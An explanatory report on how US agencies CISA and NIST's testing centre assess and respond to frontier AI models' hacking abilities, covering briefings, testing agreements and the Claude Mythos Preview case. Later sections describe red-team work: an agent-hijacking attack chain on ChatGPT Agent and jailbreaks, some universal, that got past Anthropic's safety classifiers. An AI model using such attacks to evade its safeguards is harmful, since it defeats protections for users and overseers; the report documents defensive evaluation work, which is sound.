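# How CISA and NIST work with AI developers on the hacking abilities of frontier models

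## What NIST and CISA do and what they may order

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write computer programs well can usually also find mistakes in other people's programs. In the United States, two civilian agencies do much of the work of assessing this ability and deciding how to respond. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, measures what models can do. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the civilian government's computer networks and helps others defend theirs. Neither agency can make an AI company hand over an unreleased model for inspection, so most of what they know about such models comes from what companies agree to share.

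### Flaws, exploits and the models that find them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can draft letters, solve equations and read source code. Its hacking skill comes largely from its programming skill.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, a program might copy a file into a stretch of memory without checking that the file fits. An oversized file will spill into the neighbouring memory, which may hold data that control what the computer does next. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, such as a file built so that the part that spills over makes the computer run the attacker's commands. A patch is a correction to the program, which in this example adds the missing check. Weeks or months can pass between the discovery of a flaw and the day the last affected machine is patched, and the exploit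 still works on unpatched machines during that time.

Attackers and defenders both need a model to read code, find suspicious passages and prove that a flaw is real, because a long list of mostly false alarms is of little use to either. The surest proof is an exploit. Their work differs only after that point, when defenders write a patch and attackers break in.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, compares frontier models to sensors, lasers and avionics. These goods have both civilian and military uses and fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. Frontier models also have both uses, but the comparison is weaker on controls. Member governments license exports of these goods, whereas US policy in 2026 largely left the decision to release a model to its developer.

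Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding critical vulnerabilities, but gave it to a group of American firms, the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). The federal government has taken a similar approach. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), President Trump set up a classified test for models with dangerous cyber skills and told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to those models where appropriate.

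Developers try to prevent misuse of this ability with safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make a released model refuse or block harmful requests. Safeguards do not remove the underlying skill, so evaluators cannot reliably judge what a model can do from what its public version will agree to do, or vice versa. For this reason, developers often give government evaluators versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards (2026) notes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Safeguards can also hinder defenders, because a request for a working exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or an intruder.

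### NIST: measurement without enforcement

NIST is the federal measurement laboratory. It keeps official time, maintains weights and measures, and runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. AI is one of 27 subjects in the topic menu on NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), whose title is explained below. NIST usually produces methods or standards that companies adopt because they are useful or because customers ask for them. Other laws make some NIST standards compulsory for federal agencies, but none of them requires an AI developer to submit a model for testing.

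An Associated Press report, which the Peruvian newspaper El Comercio carried as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, draws a contrast with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national safety rules. NIST can run comparable tests on AI models if it can get access to them, but it cannot set safety rules for them or keep a model off the market because of a bad result.

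A small centre inside NIST does the testing. Its name has changed twice, and most readers will know it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the mission statement on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre helps industry develop voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with developers. Under those agreements, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

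The centre also has jobs that can conflict with its role as an evaluator. It is industry's main point of contact in the government, and it represents the United States abroad against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. The centre depends on companies for access, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them, but these jobs are unusual for an evaluator and relevant to anyone reading its findings. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors (hidden ways in that a maker could leave for itself), and in that work it does not need to keep the developer's goodwill.

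### CISA: orders that stop at the government's door

CISA can give orders only to a limited set of recipients, mainly through binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. In November 2021, it issued a directive requiring those agencies to fix every flaw on its list of vulnerabilities already under attack, each by a set date. CISA urges private companies to fix the same flaws but does not require them to.

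Executive Order 14409 shows where the boundary runs even within the government. The White House divided the defence of federal networks into three parts and gave each a deadline of 30 days:

- The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, took the systems that handle intelligence, military command and similar work.
- The Secretary of War took the networks of his own department.
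- CISA, acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security, took the civilian remainder, and only there did the president call for binding operational directives.

For states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, the order requires CISA only to "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools and services, so a water utility may accept or decline the offer. Model developers are not among the recipients of directives. A directive could set out how a federal department must protect itself against a flaw that a model has found, but it could not require the model's developer to show CISA the model.

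CISA's responsibilities depend heavily on knowing what attackers will soon be able to do, but it cannot give orders to the companies that have the best evidence. NIST's need is narrower. It cannot measure a model without access to it, but lacking that access does not cause networks to fail.

### What the NSA adds

The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, collects foreign intelligence by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. It can test models against classified information that NIST's unclassified evaluations leave out. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the NSA's head to work with industry, through the agency's AI Security Center, on protecting data centres and advanced AI technology.

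### Three names for one testing centre

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 in response to President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the institute worked with more than 200 universities, companies and foreign partners on ways to measure risk. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute continued and was soon renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

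In May 2025 Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the administration was considering that title, which would have kept the word "safety", and that an early draft of the press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. In a combative statement, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

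The work changed less than the rhetoric. In a slide deck from the same month, NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's primary point of contact for testing, still within NIST, and FedScoop reported that it would keep evaluating AI's capabilities and vulnerabilities, as the institute had. The emphasis did shift from safety, in the broad sense that Biden's order had given it, towards security and competition with other countries.

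The centre's second renaming came in the autumn of 2026, probably because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints it in full. Trump instructed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their websites, reports and correspondence, as far as the law allows. NIST modified its topic page on AI the next day, and the page is now titled "Super intelligence". By 12 October, a Reuters report, which CNA published as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, used the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

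The order does not mention the centre, so the link between the two is an inference, though a fairly safe one, from the timing and the wording. The new name also puts "innovation" before "standards", which someone at the Commerce Department presumably chose.

In the order, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, including quite modest systems. Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but the centre's new title does not imply that it tests such machines or that they exist. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, agencies need not revise earlier regulations, contracts or other historical documents, so both the old and new names will remain in use for years. In late November 2026 the centre's own page still listed a "CAISI" assessment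 under the CAISSI heading. The text below uses CAISI, the shorter and better-known name, for the centre at every date after June 2025, except in quotations.

A change in whom the centre reports to may matter more than its new name. The centre is formally part of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

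### What the AI Action Plan assigned

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is a list of policy recommendations, mostly for federal agencies. It is not a statute and gave neither CAISI nor CISA new power over companies.

CAISI received the larger share of the work on frontier models. The White House wanted it to evaluate them for national security risks, including cyber risks, in partnership with their developers. It also wanted CAISI to look for backdoors and other weaknesses in foreign adversaries' AI systems. Edwards reports that when CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said they built on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to fit the plan and Lutnick's directives.

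The plan gave CISA a role in responding to attacks. It called for changes to CISA's playbooks, which set out how federal agencies should handle incidents and vulnerabilities, so that they would also cover AI systems. CISA's parent department was to create a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security, with help from CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. This division of labour seems sensible, since CAISI finds out what a model can do and CISA prepares the government for the consequences. But it works only if CAISI shares its findings with CISA, and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer consents.

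Another recommendation was that the consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that NIST had founded alongside the AI Safety Institute in 2024 should help build a measurement science for AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the result in 2026, a renamed body that had grown to about 280 members. FedScoop also notes that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, which makes it hard to judge what the first two years produced. One of the consortium's six new task groups deals with chemical and biological security. None is specifically named for cybersecurity, though the groups on testing and on risks could well take it up.

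### Briefing, access, testing, designation, licensing

In the May 2026 agreements with the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let evaluators test their models before release, but the companies kept the decision to release. ABC Color's headline said that the United States had agreed with the three companies to review their models before launch, which a reader could easily take to mean that the companies now needed permission. News reports confuse five different relations that an agency can have with a model in this way. The relation determines how much the agency knows about the model and what it can do about it.

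A **briefing** is the weakest arrangement. The developer tells officials about a model, and the officials do not use it themselves. They can ask useful questions, but they see only the results the developer chose to present and cannot rerun the tests. Any agency could receive a briefing by December 2026, because it needs no special authority to do so, only a developer willing to give one.

An agency with **access** can run the model itself. Before release, it needs the developer's agreement, either through a contract of the kind CAISI has signed or through the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409. After release, it can in principle buy access as other customers do, with the public version's safeguards in place. An agency may use its access for purposes other than evaluating the model. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 is meant to make the most advanced models "broadly available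 to national security professionals", who will mostly use them to get work done. An agency whose staff run a model every day to search their own code for flaws may still have no systematic understanding of what the model could do for an attacker.

**Testing** means giving a model defined tasks and recording how it performs. According to Edwards, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time of the May 2026 agreements. Those agreements also allow testing in classified settings with experts from other agencies. Executive Order 14409 added a separate classified process under the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with NIST in a consulting role.

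CAISI can test some models without the developer's consent. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, so CAISI could assess it without asking. Oddly, this means the government can examine a Chinese open-weight model whenever it likes but needs an American company's permission to examine that company's best unreleased model.

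As of December 2026, only the director of the NSA could **designate** a model, or put it in a legal category, based on its cyber capabilities. The director decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the order after consulting the National Cyber Director, the director of CISA and others. A developer whose model is designated may give the government early access and may choose early users together with officials, but the order requires neither. NIST has a smaller role than CISA, since the order names it only as a channel through which the Commerce Secretary gives advice on the process as a whole.

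**Licensing** would require a developer to get an agency's approval before releasing a model. As of December 2026, no US agency had this power. Section 3(c) of the order bars reading its provisions on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause does not bind Congress, where members have proposed compulsory testing before release. Such testing would amount to licensing only if release depended on the result.

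The government has some power to stop a model even without a licensing system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Under a licensing system, a developer would have to persuade an agency to approve a model before it could be used. In the Anthropic case, the government acted against one company after the model was already in use, and it relied on neither NIST's measurement mission nor CISA's power to direct federal agencies.

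## Briefings and access: CISA and Claude Mythos Preview

For about nine weeks in the spring of 2026, CISA had to rely largely on what Anthropic, the developer of Claude Mythos Preview, said about the model, while CAISI and the NSA could reportedly run it themselves. The case therefore allows a fairly clean comparison between being told about a model and being able to use it.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to selected organisations rather than the public so that those organisations could fix their software before attackers had comparable tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven other named partners received access,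 along with more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project, including some in power, water and health care. Some utilities were therefore due to receive the model at about the time that CISA, which advises them on security, got it.

### What Anthropic told CISA and CAISI

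Anthropic's announcement mentions "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities and offers help in assessing the risks, but it names no agency. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), an unnamed Anthropic official said the company had briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities before any external release and had spoken to agencies including CISA and CAISI. A company official gave much the same account in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

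Anthropic offered to help the government evaluate the model, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, but it was unclear at the time whether the government would accept. The article discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

The information in all three accounts comes from Anthropic, and CISA declined to comment to Axios. None describes the material officials saw. The best hint is in Fortune (2026), which cites an earlier Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned top officials about Mythos and large-scale cyberattacks.

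Officials who heard the briefing could check some of Anthropic's claims without the model. The company published technical details of a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A competent engineer can confirm such a flaw on an unpatched copy of the software.

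Anthropic published only hashes of its reports on many unpatched flaws. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a document, and even a small change to the document produces a different string. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can compute its hash, compare it with the published one, and confirm that the company had written the report by April.

But none of this shows how the model found the flaws. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of them without human steering, and outsiders can't check this from the flaws themselves because a flaw looks the same whoever discovered it. Outsiders also can't tell from a handful of confirmed flaws how many false alarms came with them. CISA would need to know both to judge how much a mediocre criminal group could do with such a model.

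It's also hard to know whether a developer's account overstates or understates a model's danger. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to play down the danger, but Platformer notes that critics have often accused AI companies of using ominous warnings as marketing.

### Who could run the model

Reports about access rest almost entirely on people whom the reporters did not name:

- On 14 April, Politico reported that CAISI was testing the model's hacking skill. The wire version, Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026), notes that Reuters could not immediately confirm this.
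- On 19 April, two unnamed sources said that the NSA was using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- On 21 April, two unnamed sources said that CISA did not have it, in a further report, Axios' *Scoop*.
- On 11 June, three unnamed sources, one of them a White House official, described talks about having CISA scan other agencies' networks with Mythos. The White House official called CISA's access "imminent" in Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*.
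- On 17 June, an unnamed US official said that CISA had received full access about a week earlier, and a second person confirmed that it had access. The official added that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, had set no clear parameters for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).
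- On 6 July, three unnamed people said that CISA was searching government code with Mythos, in Reuters' *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*.

The two June reports are consistent if access began around 10 or 11 June. CISA gave no comment to Axios, Defense One or Reuters. The evidence that the military used Mythos is firmer, because by mid-May the Defense Department itself said it used the model to find vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*.

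Part of the delay was legal, although officials could still receive briefings in the meantime. On 27 February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary had announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) records. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A judge blocked the designation in March, but on 29 April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited sources who said the White House was still drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation.

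The ban does not explain why CISA in particular lacked access to the model. The NSA had it by April, even though the NSA is part of the department that had quarrelled with Anthropic. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get access.

### What an agency learns by using a model

A briefing can alert an agency to a change, help it set priorities and give it a contact. But the agency cannot use a briefing to verify the developer's claims, find flaws in its own systems or learn what the developer did not look for. Agency staff have to put their own questions to the model to do that.

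Anthropic could describe what Mythos had found in OpenBSD because that code is public, but it could not have told CISA about flaws in government code it had never examined. By July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests the security of agencies across the government, was running Mythos on government code, according to one of Reuters' sources. Two of the sources said the audits had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had covered or how serious the flaws were, so its reporting doesn't show how much danger the government had been in.

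Such knowledge quickly loses precision when it passes from the people who ran the model to everyone else, as happened with the NSA's results. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, who had briefed him on Mythos by mid-May.

An unnamed official later gave a more modest account in AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. This account is more plausible, partly because it separates finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, which people easily confuse.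 The NSA declined to comment. Warner had no way to check what he had heard, even though the agency behind it had used the model itself.

On 28 October, Jay Gazlay, who was then running CISA's vulnerability work, gave the first on-the-record account of what the agency's staff had done with a frontier model. He said his team had used one on a widely used piece of software, and had turned a fairly minor flaw that could make the software stop working into one that let an attacker run commands remotely. Gazlay did not name the model in MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He also said, "I need to see proof" before telling anyone to act on a vulnerability, because most can safely go unpatched. On that view, Anthropic's count of thousands of serious flaws is a good reason to pay attention, but CISA can't use it to decide which ones to fix first.

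Outside users can also give officials information that a developer's briefing did not. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the administration restricted Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, in June because of a threat report from Amazon. CyberScoop adds that older models and Chinese open-source ones could already do what the report described. Testing one model can therefore also be misleading if nobody runs the same test on the alternatives.

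More than 100 security experts and company leaders made a similar point in a letter to the government that month. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". An agency can settle that dispute only if it can run several models on the same tasks, so a briefing from one model's developer is of little help.

CISA learned what attackers were doing by responding to break-ins, and would not have learned it from a briefing or from access to Mythos. On 30 November the agency warned that it had responded to numerous incidents in which intruders used AI agents to automate parts of an attack. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA says these attackers are faster and can reach more targets, but use the same techniques and go after the same flaws as before. These incidents are good evidence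 about tools already in circulation, but they provide none about a model that only its developer and a few partners can run.

### What Congress saw

On 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA. A committee aide said the briefings covered the companies' newest models, the implications for critical infrastructure and alleged Chinese copying of American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Nothing in the aide's account suggests that staff were able to try the models.

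A demonstration gives an audience somewhat more information. On 21 April, OpenAI showed its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 federal employees, most of whom handled day-to-day cyber work (Axios, *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). On 13 May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live for members of the House committee. An aide who attended told Government Executive that members saw how the model could identify and reason through software flaws (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026).

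People who watch this see the model do one example of the task, but they don't learn how often it fails. If the developer picked the example, they also can't tell whether it was typical. OpenAI's audience could at least apply to use the model afterwards, and government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

The sessions were still of some use to the committee. At the May briefing, members asked whether the government was using Mythos, where CISA stood, and how the Pentagon's designation had affected the company's dealings with other agencies. These were sensible questions for an oversight committee, and members could ask them without running the model. However, the committee's senior Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee missed the briefing, and one of them had to rely on a staff summary.

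### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. On 22 June the heads of their cybersecurity agencies warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, was one of six people who signed the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

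The statement was in effect a briefing by governments. By then, the NSA had reportedly used Mythos for two months and CISA for less than two weeks. But the statement doesn't name a model, describe a test or cite an incident, so a bank director could check its claims no better than CISA could check Anthropic's account in April.

It is also vague about what will happen within months. In the CNN report *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, Regan took it to mean that models capable of launching major cyberattacks were months away. CyberScoop took it to mean that hacking abilities that companies were then restricting would be broadly available within the year. Neither prediction appears explicitly in the text.

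The forecast's vagueness may not matter much for its purpose, because organisations that follow the agencies' advice will be better off even if the forecast is wrong. The agencies advised them to take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, rehearse for a breach and control who can log in. CyberScoop says governments have given much the same advice for decades.

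### When a briefing is enough

The same reasoning is the best argument for briefings from developers. Briefings are fast, and they need no contract and often no secure facility. Anthropic says it briefed CISA before releasing Mythos to anyone outside the company, whereas CISA got access about two months later. If a model is about to make attacks easier, a rough warning in April is more useful to a network defender than a precise measurement in June.

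The developer also knows more about the model at first. Anthropic's staff had spent weeks searching for flaws with Mythos before the announcement, and an agency that received the model without a briefing would have had to rediscover much of what they knew. An agency also keeps what it learns from a briefing, even if a company or a court later cuts off its access to the model. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a later model, during the dispute over Anthropic's designation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

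A developer's briefing is enough for CISA to act on when the response would be right even if the developer had exaggerated. For example, CISA could tell utilities to patch faster based on a briefing alone. But ordering every civilian agency to disconnect a particular product is disruptive, so CISA would first want proof that the flaw was real and that attackers could reach it.

Jake Braun, a former White House deputy cyber director, told Axios that "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time" and that agencies such as CISA and NIST have to turn briefings into policy. By June, two months after Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials, technology chiefs at federal agencies still had so little guidance from the White House that they were asking private companies what Mythos could do, according to several unnamed sources cited by Washington Technology.

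## Testing agreements between NIST and AI developers

CAISI could reportedly run Claude Mythos Preview about two months before CISA could. One likely reason is that NIST already had an agreement with Anthropic that covered early access to the company's major models.

Under a testing agreement, a developer lets CAISI run its models, often including unreleased ones, and CAISI tells the developer what it finds. The agreement covers a series of models. The developer still decides when to release a model and whether to change it first.

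### The agreements of 2024

NIST announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to its major new models before and after their public release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure and reduce the risks of models.

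Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, a document that records what two parties intend to do. Jackson (2024) said in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. If so, NIST could not have sued a company for withholding a model, and a company had no legal remedy for a slow or careless test.

NIST did not define a "major" model in its announcement or say how far ahead of release the institute would receive one. The timing matters because a team with three days can run prepared tests but has little time to follow up on odd results. The memoranda may settle both points, but a NIST spokesperson declined to share them because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The Congressional Research Service later noted that the agreements did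 not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier developers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement in a post on X and wrote that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. Companies would presumably also find one federal tester easier to deal with than several state ones.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships but does not name the partners or describe the changes. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies the partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic therefore had a working agreement with the Commerce Department while it was still in court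 over the Pentagon's attempt to designate it a supply-chain risk.

In 2024, NIST wrote mainly about safety risks and safety improvements. In 2026, it wrote about national security, mentioned classified testing and evaluators from other agencies, and said the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Some of the agreements' terms may be new, or NIST may have described old ones more fully.

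Nor did CAISI explain how it would judge the models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that its testing standards for the new evaluations were unclear.

*Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft's account of its agreement with NIST, reads more like a description of a research partnership than of an inspection. Microsoft says the two will develop shared methods, datasets and workflows for testing how AI systems fail and how people might misuse them. It compares the work to stress-testing airbags and brakes, but it does not mention holding back a model that does badly, whereas a carmaker may not sell a car whose brakes fail federal standards.

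Shared datasets let Microsoft and CAISI check each other's results on the same tasks. But a developer who helped write a test knows what is in it and could tune a model to pass, even unintentionally. CAISI also keeps private tests, which NIST says it built with universities and other federal agencies. These are probably a better guide to a model whose developer has an interest in the result.

### Whether Meta has joined

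Tom's Hardware concluded in May that every major American developer was taking part, but its list of five left out Meta. In June, the New York Times reported that the government was pressing Meta to sign an agreement. Herald Business, which relayed the story, described Meta as the only major American developer that had not joined. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that Meta hoped to sign.

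It is unclear whether Meta reached an agreement with CAISI. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that in early August the White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss the separate voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. That invitation did not make Meta a party to an agreement with CAISI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in late September executives from Meta and five other companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent outside evaluator. A company could apparently keep that pledge by hiring a private firm.

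Meta's position matters partly because it has released open-weight models such as Llama. CAISI can download and test such a model without an agreement, but only after it is public. If CAISI then finds a serious problem, the developer can fix the next version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Early access is therefore especially valuable for open-weight models. According to Pardesi and Dey, officials told developers that the White House framework would not apply to open-weight models, so an agreement with CAISI may be the only formal route to testing these models before release.

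### What the agreements allow

NIST and the companies have disclosed enough to show what CAISI can do under the agreements:

- CAISI can test a model before its release, when changes are easiest to make, and again afterwards, when it can examine the finished product that customers use.
- Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. NIST says "frequently", which suggests that they do not always do so.
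- CAISI can test in classified settings, where evaluators can draw on secret information about how foreign governments attack computer networks. NIST did not say how often this happens.
- Evaluators from other agencies can take part. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across government that CAISI convenes.
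- CAISI can tell the developer what it found, and the developer can use the findings to improve the product.

The taskforce may let agencies without their own agreements take part in the testing. It does not replace having a model to work with, though, and CISA still had to wait for Mythos.

NIST has published much less about what happens when it and a developer disagree. It calls the product improvements voluntary, and nothing it or the companies have disclosed would prevent a developer from declining a particular test. A developer can probably refuse, though it would likely lose some goodwill.

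NIST has also not described any duty to wait for a test to end before releasing a model, or any minimum testing period. The White House's separate framework provides for a 30-day window, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework's text was also unpublished. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting, after which the developer decides whether to release the model.

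It is also unclear who decides whether to publish the results. When CAISI's tests led to changes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, the companies described the findings in their own posts, and NIST only directed readers to them. CAISI has published its own detailed reports on Chinese open-weight models, whose developers had no agreement with it. This suggests that American developers have at least some say over publication, though CAISI might also choose to withhold results to keep their trust.

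### One evaluation from handover to repair

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a CAISI test from start to finish. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, for example by visiting websites where the user has logged in. An attacker who took control of it could do a lot of harm in the user's name.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to the system, and a CAISI team that included specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents used it to learn how the system was built. After the release in July 2025, the team began trying to break into the version that customers were using. Testers carry out such attacks, known as red-teaming, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find.

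CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers that the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections prevented attackers from exploiting the flaws. After further analysis, it found a way past those protections by combining ordinary software flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents. The complete attack worked about half the time.

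CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day, which is very fast for a software fix. OpenAI runs the product on its own servers, so it did not have to wait for customers to install an update.

At first, CAISI had two flaws to report to OpenAI, and both looked harmless. It made the serious finding only because its team had time to look again, which is a good argument against very short testing windows.

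This case is also a good argument for giving CAISI access after release. OpenAI says that early access helped CAISI understand the product, but that CAISI attacked it after release. Some customers had therefore probably been using a vulnerable product. OpenAI does not say how long the flaws had been there or whether anyone else had found them.

The test examined what an attacker could do to an AI product. It did not measure how much the model could help an attacker break into other systems, which is the question Mythos raised. OpenAI says CAISI had been evaluating its models' cyber abilities for more than a year, but it describes no model changes that resulted from this work.

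CAISI did use the model's abilities in one respect. Its team had ChatGPT Agent help in the search for flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

### Tests of Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic asked CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that monitor what users send to a model and what the model produces, and block harmful content. They tested several versions of the filters, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed those models. A jailbreak is a way of getting around such safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request.

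Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the testers: prototypes of its filters, models with every level of protection from none to full, the scores that the filters assigned to each message, design documents, and a record of known weaknesses. At critical times, Anthropic was in touch with the testers every day.

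Before and after deployment, the testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them. In some cases, misleading text was enough. Anthropic says it patched the flaws that depended on misleading text and improved its filters in response to others. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper problem, so the company redesigned the structure of its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. When it published its account, it was still making improvements in response to another universal jailbreak.

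Anthropic does not say how long its repairs took, so outsiders cannot compare its speed with OpenAI's. It also describes the American and British testers' findings together, so readers cannot tell which were CAISI's, though CAISI clearly took part.

The British institute's work with OpenAI is better documented, although it concerned safeguards against biological misuse rather than hacking. Starting in May 2025, its testers probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The teams met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and in response OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters.

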